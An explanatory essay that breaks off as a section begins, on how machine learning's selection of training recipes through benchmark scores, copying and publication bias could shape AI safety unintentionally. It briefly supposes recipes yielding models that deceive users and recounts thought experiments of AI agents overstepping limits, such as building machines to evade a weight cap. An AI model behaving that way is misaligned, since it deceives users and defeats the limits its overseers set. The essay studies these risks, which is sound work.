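# How the machine learning field selects training methods, and whether it selects for safety

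## How a research field selects training methods

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote down. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure changes the weights a little at a time until the network does well on its examples. There are many ways to set up this procedure, and company laboratories, university groups and individuals keep trying new ones. They compare methods by their scores on shared tests, publish the ones that do well and build on what others have published. The field as a whole is therefore searching for training methods, although no single laboratory plans the search.

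The field's search for training methods matters for AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Training moves a model's weights towards a target that the developer chose. The field also favors training methods that produce high scores on shared tests, and those tests may not measure traits that people care about, such as honesty.

### Recipes, seeds and sweeps

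Before a training run starts, a team makes many decisions, including the architecture (the layout of the network's computations), the data and how to filter it, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights), and often later stages of training that teach the model, for example, to follow instructions. The recipe is everything another team would need to train the model again, except the random seed. The seed is the number the computer uses to generate the random parts of a run, mainly the starting values of the weights and the order of the training examples.

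Many of the decisions in a recipe are numbers. Practitioners call them hyperparameters, to keep them apart from the weights, which the run learns by itself. A standard example is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Cooper, Lu and De Sa (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, describe the arrangement as a double loop. In the inner loop a training algorithm adjusts the weights. In the outer loop a person or a program looks for the best hyperparameters, which in symbols are

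λ* = argmin over λ in Λ of E[ L(x; A(M, X)) ]

Here λ is one setting of the hyperparameters and Λ is the range of settings the team allows. A is the training algorithm and M is the model, and both depend on λ. X is the training data. L measures the trained model's error on a fresh example x, and E is the average over all such examples. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so teams estimate it on examples they kept out of training.

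The standard practice is to keep two sets of examples out of training: a validation set for choosing between versions of a model, and a test set for scoring the final one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets different teams compare their results. A famous one is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) gives its size as 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, and reports that tens of thousands of papers have used it. It also notes that most of those papers developed and tested their models on the same validation set, so researchers often don't follow the standard practice strictly.

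Suppose a small team wants to train a model to answer school science questions. It chooses five learning rates and four values of weight decay (a setting that keeps the weights small), trains one model for each of the twenty combinations, and scores them all on 1,000 held-back questions. Two runs fail, seventeen score between 68 and 72 percent, and one scores 74. The team keeps that one and writes up its settings. Each of the twenty is called a candidate, and the planned series of runs is called a sweep. Trying every combination of listed values, as here, is grid search, and drawing the values at random is random search. Jamieson points out in *Hyperband*, a set of conference slides, that every combination needs a full training run, so a team with little compute can try few of them.

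Real sweeps can be smaller than this. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) tried four learning rates for Google's language model BERT on each task of a language benchmark and reported the best score.

A sweep can only find settings that are on its grid, so the choice of grid can change which method wins. Cooper and colleagues reran a well-known comparison, on an image-recognition network, between plain stochastic gradient descent and the same method with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step. They tried two reasonable lists of learning rates and averaged the results over five random seeds. Plain stochastic gradient descent won with the original list, at a learning rate of 1, and momentum won with the other list, which left out 1.

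### From one team to the field

Outsiders never see nineteen of the example team's twenty candidates. The remaining one must pass three filters before it influences other teams' models: the team must report it, it must beat the best published result, and others must copy it.

The choice of what to report eliminates more candidates than any other step. Arora and Zhang write that teams use automated search to try a huge number of models and then publish only the best. Researchers jokingly call the same search done by hand "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that lower the error. Wiktionary traces the phrase to the machine learning researcher David McAllester, and the earliest quotation it lists is a tweet from April 2011.

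In *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019) describe students who start from a baseline or an earlier record, change things by trial and error without a firm hypothesis, and keep following any change that helps a little until they have something publishable. Then they find an explanation for it. Failed attempts mostly go unreported, partly because authors fear that they would devalue the positive result and partly because journals prefer successes. Gencoglu and colleagues find the two causes hard to separate, and they present their account as a discussion by insiders that may not be exhaustive. They also point out a side effect that matters for selection. A method may fail only because somebody implemented it badly, and if nobody reports the failure, nobody else has a reason to look for the mistake.

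The requirement to beat the published best is most explicit in the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a fixed level of error on held-back text. The record table in the contest's code repository, *modded-nanogpt*, starts at 45 minutes in May 2024. A better learning rate and a different way of encoding word positions cut the time to 31.4 minutes in June, and Muon, a new optimizer, cut it to 24.9. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants had reached about 3 minutes by January 2025, made no further progress until July, and then cut the time by another 20 percent.

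Ordinary research has no such clear endpoint. Researchers normally have to show that their method outperforms a baseline from earlier work. Cooper and colleagues observe that a researcher can pass review as long as the tuning seems reasonable, which leaves room to adjust the hyperparameter grid until the new method beats the baseline.

Copying connects one round of selection to the next. In the speedrun, contestants copy directly, by improving a script that already contains the earlier improvements. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turns the contest into 19 tasks for AI agents and gives the agent the previous record's training script in each task.

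Muon has since spread beyond the contest. In *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a team building language models for Portuguese describes trying Muon after seeing promising results and anecdotal evidence from large deployments. In a pilot on about 25 billion tokens (word fragments), the team compared the older optimizer AdamW alone with AdamW and Muon together. Training was steadier with Muon, with a volatility of 0.077 against 0.191, and the team put the combination into its full recipe. In *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, lists Muon among the main upgrades in its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

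People who copy a recipe usually take all of it, including parts that do nothing for them. *DGA-Muon* (2026) reports experiments that start from NanoChat, an open recipe whose developers had already tuned it through several rounds of automated search. Switching off the optimizer's adaptive scaling step for the network's square attention matrices left the validation error essentially the same. Replacing the recipe's modified weight decay with the standard version made training clearly worse, although the two components had looked equally established from the outside.

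Nobody has to direct this selection. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) recall Darwin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variation affects survival or reproduction, and offspring inherit it. They argue that research habits meet all three, because laboratories work differently, the habits that lead to publications also lead to jobs, and students learn habits from their mentors or imitate successful people they have never met. In their simulation, methods deteriorate when publication is rewarded, even though no researcher cheats. Their subject is science in general, and their data come mostly from the behavioral and social sciences. In machine learning, the variation comes from every team's tinkering and the selection from the three filters. Inheritance is more exact because training scripts, unlike laboratory habits, are copied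 without error.

An outer optimizer is a process that chooses among training methods rather than adjusting a model's weights. A single team's sweep is a small outer optimizer, and the field as a whole is a much larger one. In the narrower sense, an optimizer is an algorithm such as Muon, which is one component of a training recipe.

### What a copied recipe carries with it

The example team could keep either the trained weights that scored 74 percent or the recipe that produced them. The weights retain whatever the run gained from a lucky seed, but anyone who reuses the recipe starts from a new seed. If three new runs scored 72, 71 and 73 percent, the recipe would typically score about 72, and about two points of the original score would have come from the lucky seed.

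Sellam and colleagues call the trained model the artifact and the method behind it the procedure. To separate the two, they trained BERT 25 times with the same settings, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialized chips. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models. It beat all of them at recognizing duplicate questions but did worse than they did on a reading-comprehension benchmark. The team suspected that chance and small differences in the training setup both contributed, because it could not reproduce the original exactly. *PolyPythias* (2025) extends the approach to a family of language models at five sizes, with ten random seeds for each size.

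Scientific practice also favors recipes that work across random seeds. Arora and Zhang point out that referees who repeat an experiment use their own random starting weights and end up with very different weights but, if all is well, a similar score. They define a training method as reproducible only if it works for most seeds, say at least half, so a recipe that needed a rare seed would not qualify. Traits that a recipe produces in nearly every run, including unwanted ones, pass to everyone who copies it. If a recipe makes only one model in twenty behave strangely, selecting it for its score does not make that behavior universal in later models.

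Some luck persists when a model is retrained with a different seed. A model that would correctly answer 72 percent of all possible science questions can easily score a point or two higher on a particular thousand. If later teams test on the same thousand, a recipe whose settings happen to suit those questions will keep part of its advantage. Arora and Zhang argue that each published model passes on a little information about the test set in this way. Luck also spreads through downloaded weights. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers often build on a released one and inherit the accidents of its training. Sellam and colleagues observe that most published results in their area depend on a small number of such releases.

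### Edge instantiation

The AI safety literature offers a hypothesis about why the strength of this selection could matter. According to the Alignment Forum's page on *edge instantiation*, for most goals that people might write down for an advanced AI agent, the highest-scoring solution is a strange extreme. The researcher Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, trained on pictures of smiling people. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the highest-scoring outcome would be a universe full of molecule-sized smiley faces, since more faces fit if they are smaller. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued more generally that maximizing some features of a solution tends to drive unconstrained features to extreme values. Simple repairs tend to fail. An agent told to fill a cauldron may flood the room. If it is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms, it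 can build other machines to do the moving. If four buckets are enough, it can still add safeguards without end to raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. These are thought experiments, and the page describes the problem as much less severe for agents that are not advanced.

Gradient descent searches over weights, and developers know that they are running it. The field's choice among training recipes is a further search with a different target, the benchmark score, and it continues after any one training run has ended. A developer who considers only gradient descent will therefore underestimate the total optimization behind a model. The underestimate is larger if the field has tried more recipes, if those recipes differed more from each other, and if the field was stricter about keeping only the best.

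### The argument in four premises

An argument about the field as a whole follows from these pieces. Its conclusion is that selection among training methods can shape the safety of AI systems without any developer intending it. It has four premises:

1. The field tries far more recipes than any one team's sweep.
2. Whether a recipe survives depends mainly on its benchmark scores.
3. Others copy the winners, so that selection accumulates from one round to the next.
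4. Some safety-relevant properties do not enter the scores, and selection leaves them to chance or makes them worse.

A safety-relevant property is a trait that bears on harm, such as honesty, staying within instructions, or reasoning that people can monitor. The last premise covers two different outcomes. If honesty varies between recipes independently of their scores, choosing the top scorer is the same as choosing at random with respect to honesty. Selection makes models less honest only if higher-scoring recipes tend to produce less honest models. A benchmark that does not penalize wrong answers could create this link, because a model that guesses confidently would score higher than one that admits it does not know.

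## How many methods are tried, and how much selection that amounts to

No one keeps a record of every training recipe tried. The evidence for the first premise, that the field tries far more recipes than any one team does in a sweep, must therefore come from partial counts of papers, computing budgets and AI agents.

### Papers, computing budgets and agents

Conferences publish the most exact figures. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290 (24.52 percent), according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). CVPR 2026, a leading computer vision conference, received 16,092 submissions and accepted 4,089, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). Submissions to CVPR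 rose 24 percent in one year and more than doubled in five. Together the two conferences received about 37,700 papers.

The number of submissions is only a rough guide to the number of recipes tried. Many papers offer theory, data or evaluations instead, and authors often resubmit a rejected paper to the next conference, so the same project can appear in both totals. But a paper that does propose a recipe usually leaves out the candidates its authors discarded. If every submission represented a sweep of twenty runs, like the school-science team's, the two conferences would represent about 750,000 candidates. Twenty is only an illustration, since authors rarely report how many runs they tried.

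Public hubs, where people upload trained weights, and leaderboards, which rank submitted models by score, contain many models that never appear in papers. Their totals are hard to interpret because many uploads are compressed or lightly retrained copies of the same few models, and a team can submit only its best run to a leaderboard.

Companies do a large part of the searching and publish little about it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, examined how three companies spend their research and development computing budgets. At all three, final training runs took a small share, leaving most of the money for experiments and other development work. Epoch AI cautions that experiments get less computation for the same money, because chips sit idle between runs, after failed jobs and during debugging. The budget also doesn't show how many methods a company tried, since it can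 spend the same amount on ten large trial runs or ten thousand small ones.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, but it doesn't give a total number of experiments. The increase may be partly due to OpenAI having much more computing power by then, and partly due to AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor. By mid-August OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor.

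Computing power limits how many experiments a company can run, and companies can easily move it from one line of research to another. On August 7, OpenAI imposed extra security rules on work with its Astra model. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to one kind of training experiment on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the loss. OpenAI interprets this as researchers finding other uses for the same chips. A restriction on one model may therefore only slightly reduce the number of candidate methods a company tries.

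The largest published figure comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company's monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Neither number is a count of recipes, because an agent doing engineering work may be fixing a bug or watching somebody else's run, and an agent makes many decisions in one task.

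The figure of 30,000 agents is not enough to estimate how many new recipes Anthropic tries. If one agent in a hundred tried one a day, Anthropic would try about 110,000 a year. If one in ten tried ten a day, it would try about 11 million. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warns that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. This applies to the figures from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

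### Agents that search for training recipes

A smaller but much more exact count comes from agents whose only job is to improve a training recipe. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent begins each trial by reading a log of earlier trials. It then writes down a hypothesis, changes the training code and submits it. A separate program trains and scores the model and adds the result to the log, even if the trial crashed or broke a rule. After launch, no human chose a proposal, repaired a failed trial or changed a score.

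The agents improved the public starting recipe on all three tasks:

| Task | What the score measures | Trials | Improvements | Start and best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Error of a small language model on held-back text, with limits on size and time | 900 | 36 | 1.0810 to 1.0722 (0.81% lower) |
| NanoChat-D12 | CORE, a test score for language models, after training on a fixed budget | 200 | 5 | 0.1618 to 0.2244 (38.7% higher) |
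| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Seconds needed to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy | 97 | 4 | 26.36 to 25.15 (4.59% lower) |

Of the 1,197 trials, 45 were improvements and 592 ran correctly without improving anything. The other 560 crashed, exceeded a limit or missed the required accuracy. The number of submitted candidates can therefore be about twice the number of usable ones.

To keep agents from faking results, Ning and colleagues gave them no control over the scoring code, checked for edits that touched the scoring in the NanoChat evaluation, and timed the CIFAR-10 runs with an outside script. These checks do not rule out lucky results, because the NanoChat starting score came from a single run and a search that keeps the best of many noisy scores tends to keep some lucky ones. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) re-analyzed public sweeps in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*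 and found that in about 10 percent of cases the setting that looked best did worse on fresh data than the default or the first one tried.

Agents of this kind can produce candidates quickly. Ten of them working in parallel on Parameter Golf completed about 18 trials an hour, which would be more than 400 a day. The work can also be cheap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended AI safety problem for a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers in a week. Anthropic ran and published the demonstration itself, and success on one problem with a clear score does not show how well agents do on others.

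Reusing published work has become easier too. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce a paper's results when given its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. An agent that can rerun a published method can also start trying variations of it.

### Counting selection in bits

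Keeping one of N candidates amounts to log2 N bits of selection, so each doubling of the number of candidates adds one bit. Choosing from a thousand candidates is about 10 bits, from a million about 20, and from a billion about 30. A sweep of twenty runs is 4.3 bits. The 37,700 conference papers are about 15 bits, or between 19 and 20 if each paper represents twenty runs. The two guesses about Anthropic's agents differ by a factor of a hundred, but they come to 17 and 23 bits.

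We can compare the filters that a recipe passes through on the same scale. A conference that accepts one paper in four applies 2 bits of selection. A team that writes up the best of twenty runs has already applied about 4.3 bits before reviewers see the paper.

Bits are useful because they limit how much selection can raise the probability of an outcome. If a team draws N recipes independently from the same pool and keeps one, any outcome is at most N times as likely as it would be with a single random draw. This limit holds however the team chooses, and it applies even to outcomes that nobody thought to measure.

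Suppose one recipe in a million in some pool produces a model that deceives its users. Selecting from a sweep of twenty randomly drawn recipes can raise the probability of choosing such a recipe from one in a million to at most one in 50,000, and a field that tries a thousand can raise it to at most one in 1,000. With a million candidates, this limit reaches 100 percent and no longer excludes anything, although the chance that at least one of them produces a deceptive model is only 63 percent.

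Selection reaches the limit only if recipes with the property score higher than all the others. If the scores are unrelated to deception, the probability stays at one in a million. If the scores favor a trait, the more candidates there are, the rarer the trait can be and still become likely through selection. One team's sweep is very unlikely to select a one-in-a-million trait, but a field that tries a million independent recipes could.

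### Why a larger field adds little in one round

The N-fold limit covers the worst case. A more typical question is how far the best candidate's score lies above the average. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure the lead in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The expected lead of the best candidate is then:

| Independent candidates | Bits | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations |
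|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.86 |

Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the best one's expected lead over the average by only 1.62 standard deviations. If recipes' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of a thousand would lead the average by about 6.5 points and the best of a million by about 9.7.

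High scores become rarer at an accelerating rate. On a normal curve, about one candidate in 740 lies more than 3 standard deviations above the average, about one in 32,000 lies above 4, and about one in 3.5 million lies above 5. Each step needs a larger multiple of candidates than the one before. With N candidates, the expected lead of the best one, in standard deviations, cannot exceed the square root of 2 ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The lead grows roughly with the square root of the number of bits (log₂ N), so doubling the bits raises it by only about 40 percent.

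Gains also flattened in Parameter Golf, although its trials built on one another. The first 200 trials lowered the error by 0.73 percent, and the other 700 brought the total reduction to only 0.81 percent.

Real scores may not follow a normal curve. If a few recipes are far better than the rest, a larger search gains more than the table suggests, because it is more likely to find one of them. A test with a maximum score has the opposite effect, because candidates near the top have little room to differ.

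### Selection over repeated rounds

The third premise, that others copy the winners, changes this arithmetic. Suppose that in each round the field tries N variants of the current recipe, keeps the best scorer and starts the next round from it. After G rounds, the limit on selection is

G × log2 N bits

Suppose each of G rounds produces N variants, one of which becomes the parent for the next round. Selecting the parents can make any outcome at most N^G times as likely as picking them at random would. For ten rounds of 100 candidates, the limit is 100^10, or about 66 bits of selection. If the field tried the same 1,000 candidates in a single round, the limit would be about 10 bits.

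Scores could rise in proportion to the number of rounds if variants differed from their parent by the same normal spread in every round and the next generation inherited the whole gain. The best of 100 variants gains 2.51 standard deviations on average, so ten rounds would add about 25, while a single round of 1,000 would add 3.24. After ten rounds, a lineage chosen at random would typically end about 3 standard deviations from where it began, in no particular direction. A field of moderate size that copies its winners many times can therefore improve much more than a huge field that selects once.

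In practice selection stays well below the limit of G × log2 N bits, which assumes that all the selection acts on the outcome in question. To reach the limit for a trait like honesty, the scores would have to favor or penalize that trait as strongly as possible in every round. Scores also partly reflect luck, which does not carry over to a new training run. Improvements may not combine, for example when two changes remove the same bottleneck. Selection is weaker still because research groups do not all restart from the single best recipe, so some weaker recipes are also developed further.

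Ning and colleagues' data give an idea of how loose the limit is. The Parameter Golf agents found 36 improvements in 900 trials, or one for every 25. Treated as 36 rounds of 25 candidates, the search has a limit of about 167 bits, compared with 10 bits for one round of 900. The search lowered the error by 0.81 percent. The starting recipe was already the best public entry, so the agents had little room to improve it. Bits measure how strongly a process could favor one outcome over another, and they do not measure how much better the result is.

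Copying also works better when researchers know what has already failed. Ning and colleagues repeated the first 200 Parameter Golf trials with agents that saw the current best score but no record of earlier attempts. These agents found 3 improvements instead of 16, and none in their last 125 trials. They exceeded the evaluation time limit on 61.5 percent of trials, versus 19.0 percent for agents with the full log. Human teams mostly leave their failures unreported, so machine learning at large probably gets less out of each round than the agents with the full log did.

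### When researchers redesign the candidates

The limits above assume that the way of generating candidates stays the same. That assumption fails when researchers understand why a method works, because they then propose variants that random tinkering would almost never produce.

In the NanoChat search, an agent noticed that the model's attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, were running on slow code. It changed their design so that all twelve layers could use a faster version. This freed time in the training budget, which later agents used to train on more text. One of their trials raised the CORE score by 0.0334, more than half of the total gain of 0.0626. Random edits to the training script would hardly ever make both changes in the right order, so the search made its result far more than 200 times as likely as random edits would have, although it ran only 200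 trials.

The number of candidates tried therefore limits how much selection can have happened, but not how much design contributed. A researcher who already knows how to make a model more honest, or more deceptive, may need only one attempt. That attempt involves zero bits of selection, but its outcome can be extremely unlikely under random variation. For the field's history, nobody can use the number of recipes tried to compute a limit on the combined effect of selection and design, because insight has changed what people try in almost every round.

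The estimate therefore depends on whether AI agents contribute more candidates or more insight. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 140 research tasks in twelve areas of machine learning. Each task lets an agent change one component, such as an architecture block or a training objective, but not win by enlarging the model or altering the evaluation. The agent's method must work in at least three different settings, and it competes with at least three strong human methods. Agents were better at tuning existing methods than inventing new ones, and they were far from reliably beating the human designs. More search, computing power or background information did not by themselves fix this. Lyu and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of the scientific judgment needed to plan experiments and interpret the results.

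Laboratories have released newer models since those tests, but later reports from inside the companies are consistent with the results. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed internal data at Anthropic and found that the company develops its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, says METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

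McCandlish adds that Anthropic redacted much of the METR report, including what exactly drives the speedup, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it comes from trying more recipes and how much from trying better ones. On the evidence so far, agents mainly increase the number of candidate recipes, and people still do most of the redesign.

### The effective number of candidates

In a large field of candidate methods, many are similar because teams start from the same open code and released weights and follow the same fashions. Choosing among a thousand near-copies therefore amounts to much less selection than choosing among a thousand different recipes. The effective number of candidates is the number of independent ones that would give the same amount of selection.

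Similarity among candidates can drastically reduce their effective number. Suppose the scores of every pair of candidates have the same correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Whatever the candidates share raises or lowers all their scores together, so it doesn't help the best one stand out, and its expected lead is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, this halves the expected lead of the best of a million candidates from 4.86 standard deviations to 2.43, about what 80 independent candidates would give.

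Ning and colleagues measured something close to this for their agents. They compared the wording of the hypotheses, put similar ones into the same cluster and computed

effective number = exp(H), where H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the share of proposals in cluster i. For 200 proposals, the effective number ranges from 1, if they all fall into one cluster, to 200, if they all fall into different clusters. The 900 Parameter Golf proposals had an effective number of 439.6.

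Most of the repetition came later in the run. The first 200 proposals had an effective number of 134.8, or 67 percent of the actual count, and by the end of the run the share had fallen to 49 percent. Ning and colleagues also ran three other arrangements for 200 trials each:

| Arrangement | Effective number of proposals | Improvements | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with a shared log | 134.8 | 16 | 0.73% |
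| Ten specialists without the log | 121.7 | 3 | 0.33% |
| Ten agents with identical instructions and a shared log | 41.1 | 10 | 0.60% |
| One agent | 61.9 | 14 | 0.52% |

Each specialist had a separate assignment, such as the architecture, the optimizer or the tokenizer (the component that splits text into word fragments). Ten agents with identical instructions produced less varied ideas than a single agent did. The single agent used 35 of its 200 trials on one cluster of similar ideas, and 32 of those 35 trials crashed.

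The specialists without a log had many different ideas and did worst, so variety alone did not determine the result. Each arrangement ran only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

With 200 proposals, identical instructions lowered the limit on selection from 7.6 bits to 5.4. A loss of 2.2 bits is small in one round, but ten rounds with the same loss would lower the total limit by 22 bits.

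These figures describe proposals, not trained models. Hypotheses worded differently can lead to nearly the same model, and similar hypotheses can lead to very different scores if one run crashes. The figures also depend on how similar two texts must be to share a cluster. Measuring the models directly would require training all the candidates and comparing their answers or errors question by question, which takes far more compute than comparing text.

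The same caution applies to the 30,000 agents at Anthropic. If many of them run on the same few models and receive similar instructions, their effective number could be a small fraction of 30,000, as it was for the ten agents with identical instructions. If thousands of researchers give them different problems, it could be a much larger fraction. Anthropic has published the number of agents but not how much their work overlaps.

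## Publication bias and which published methods hold up

A field can select strongly for good methods only if it can distinguish them from methods that scored well by luck, and researchers know other teams' methods mostly through the scores those teams chose to publish. Successful results tend to be published while failures are not. This is called publication bias, and it distorts the record even when every author is honest. Suppose twenty teams test the same useless idea, and each has a 5 percent chance of seeing a convincing gain by luck. On average, one team sees a gain and publishes it, the other nineteen move on, and readers find one success and no failures.

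This matters for the second premise, that a recipe's survival depends mainly on its scores, and the third, that others copy the winners. If researchers copy whatever has the best published score, the field improves less in each round than published results suggest.

### The winner's curse

The top-scoring candidate tends to score lower when measured again, because part of its lead was luck. This is called the winner's curse.

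Suppose a field tries 1,000 recipes. A recipe's true quality is the average score it would earn over many training runs, and it varies between recipes with a standard deviation of 1. Each team runs its recipe once, and chance adds noise that also has a standard deviation of 1. If quality and noise are independent and both follow a normal curve, the measured scores have a standard deviation of

√(1² + 1²) = 1.41

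The best of 1,000 recipes scores 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average. The standard deviation of the scores is 1.41, so the winner's expected score is 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58 above the mean. Quality and noise contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any recipe's lead over the mean comes from its quality. When another team runs the winning recipe again, its expected score is 2.29 above the mean.

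For other mixtures of quality and noise, the winner's expected real lead is

m × q² / √(q² + e²)

Here m is the best candidate's expected lead in standard deviations, q is the standard deviation of true quality, and e is the standard deviation of the noise. Without noise, the winner's expected quality would be 3.24. A noiseless choice among about 55 recipes would give 2.29, so in this example noise cuts the useful selection from 10 bits to fewer than 6.

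Running each recipe several times can help more than trying more recipes. With the same 1,000 training runs, the field could test 250 recipes four times each instead of 1,000 recipes once each. Averaging four runs halves the noise, and the winner's expected quality rises from 2.29 to 2.52.

A lucky record score also blocks better methods. A recipe with a true quality of 3 is better than the typical winner in the example, but a single run of it would beat a published score of 4.58 only about 6 percent of the time. Its developers would probably abandon it unless they reran the record-holding recipe themselves.

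### What authors report

The most detailed count of one-sided reporting comes from research on machine learning in physics. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed research that uses neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems. Conventional numerical programs already solve these equations, so the main attraction of a neural network is speed. Of the 232 abstracts in a random sample of articles that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both kinds, and none mentioned only negative ones.

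McGreivy and Hakim then looked for every article that compared the speed of a machine learning solver with that of a conventional program. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that the machine learning solver was faster. They counted a comparison as fair only if the two methods were equally accurate or took equally long, and if the conventional program was an efficient one. A conventional program runs faster when it computes a coarser answer, so a comparison with a slow, highly accurate run can exaggerate the machine learning solver's advantage. Sixty of the 76 articles failed at least one of the two conditions. The articles with fair comparisons tended to claim smaller gains.

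McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparisons from ten articles using stronger conventional programs. The conventional program did better in seven of the ten. One claimed speedup of a thousand times shrank to seven times, and a method reported as 24 times faster was ten times slower.

The review also checked how often articles report speed when a method is expected to be slower. Physics-informed neural networks, a popular kind of solver, are well known to be slower than conventional programs on these problems. In a random sample of 60 articles about them, 7 reported speed relative to conventional methods, 5 of them in the abstract. Among the 76 articles that claimed to beat conventional methods, 61 put the speed comparison in the abstract. The contrast between 8 and 80 percent exaggerates the bias, because the 76 came from a set limited to articles that compared speed. Some researchers may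 also have left out the comparison because they thought readers already knew the result. Still, 7 out of 60 is a low rate for a result that potential users would want to know.

McGreivy and Hakim present all this as evidence of biased reporting, not proof. They judged the baselines themselves, in their own specialty, and they attribute part of the problem to machine learning researchers who know little about numerical methods. People who publish training recipes usually know the competing recipes better, so the rate of 79 percent probably does not apply to them. But they also make many choices about what to test and report, and conferences and employers reward them for positive results too.

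Another sign of publication bias is that small studies report better results than large ones. More data should make a classifier more accurate or leave it unchanged. In studies that diagnose brain disorders from scans or speech, however, the reported accuracy falls as the number of subjects grows. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, model the accuracy that a team measures with n subjects as

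y(n) = A + α n^β + w(n)

A is the accuracy the method would approach with unlimited data. Both α and β are negative, so the middle term describes how far a method trained on n subjects falls short of A. The last term, w(n), is random, and its average and spread both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The average is above zero because teams that keep adjusting a model against the same test data inflate its score. A team publishes only if y(n) exceeds a threshold.

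The threshold produces the pattern in the literature. Suppose a classifier is right 75 percent of the time and the threshold is 80 percent. In a test on 50 people, the standard error is about 6 points and the classifier passes by luck about one time in five, while in a test on 5,000 people the standard error is 0.6 points and it practically never passes.

Saidi and colleagues fitted the model to published results and compared its estimates of A with later large studies:

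| Diagnosis from brain scans | Estimated limit on accuracy (95% interval) | Accuracy in a later large study | Sample size of that study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

For autism, the corrected estimate was still 12 points too high. The model assumes that all the methods in a field share one learning curve, which is a strong simplification, and three comparisons is a small sample. Benchmarks for language models often have thousands of questions, which reduces this kind of sampling noise, but results still vary between training runs.

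Some psychology journals use registered reports to avoid filtering out negative results. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) explains that researchers submit their question, hypotheses and methods before they run the experiment. The journal decides on that basis and publishes the paper whatever the result. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues in which 96 percent of 152 standard psychology papers reported positive results, against 44 percent of 71 registered reports. The filter may not explain the whole difference, because researchers choose which format to use and may prefer registered reports for riskier questions. No comparable figures exist for training recipes.

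### Re-tests of changes to the transformer

Since the record of failures is missing, the best evidence on published methods comes from teams that rebuild many of them and compare them under the same conditions. These comparisons have mainly focused on the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

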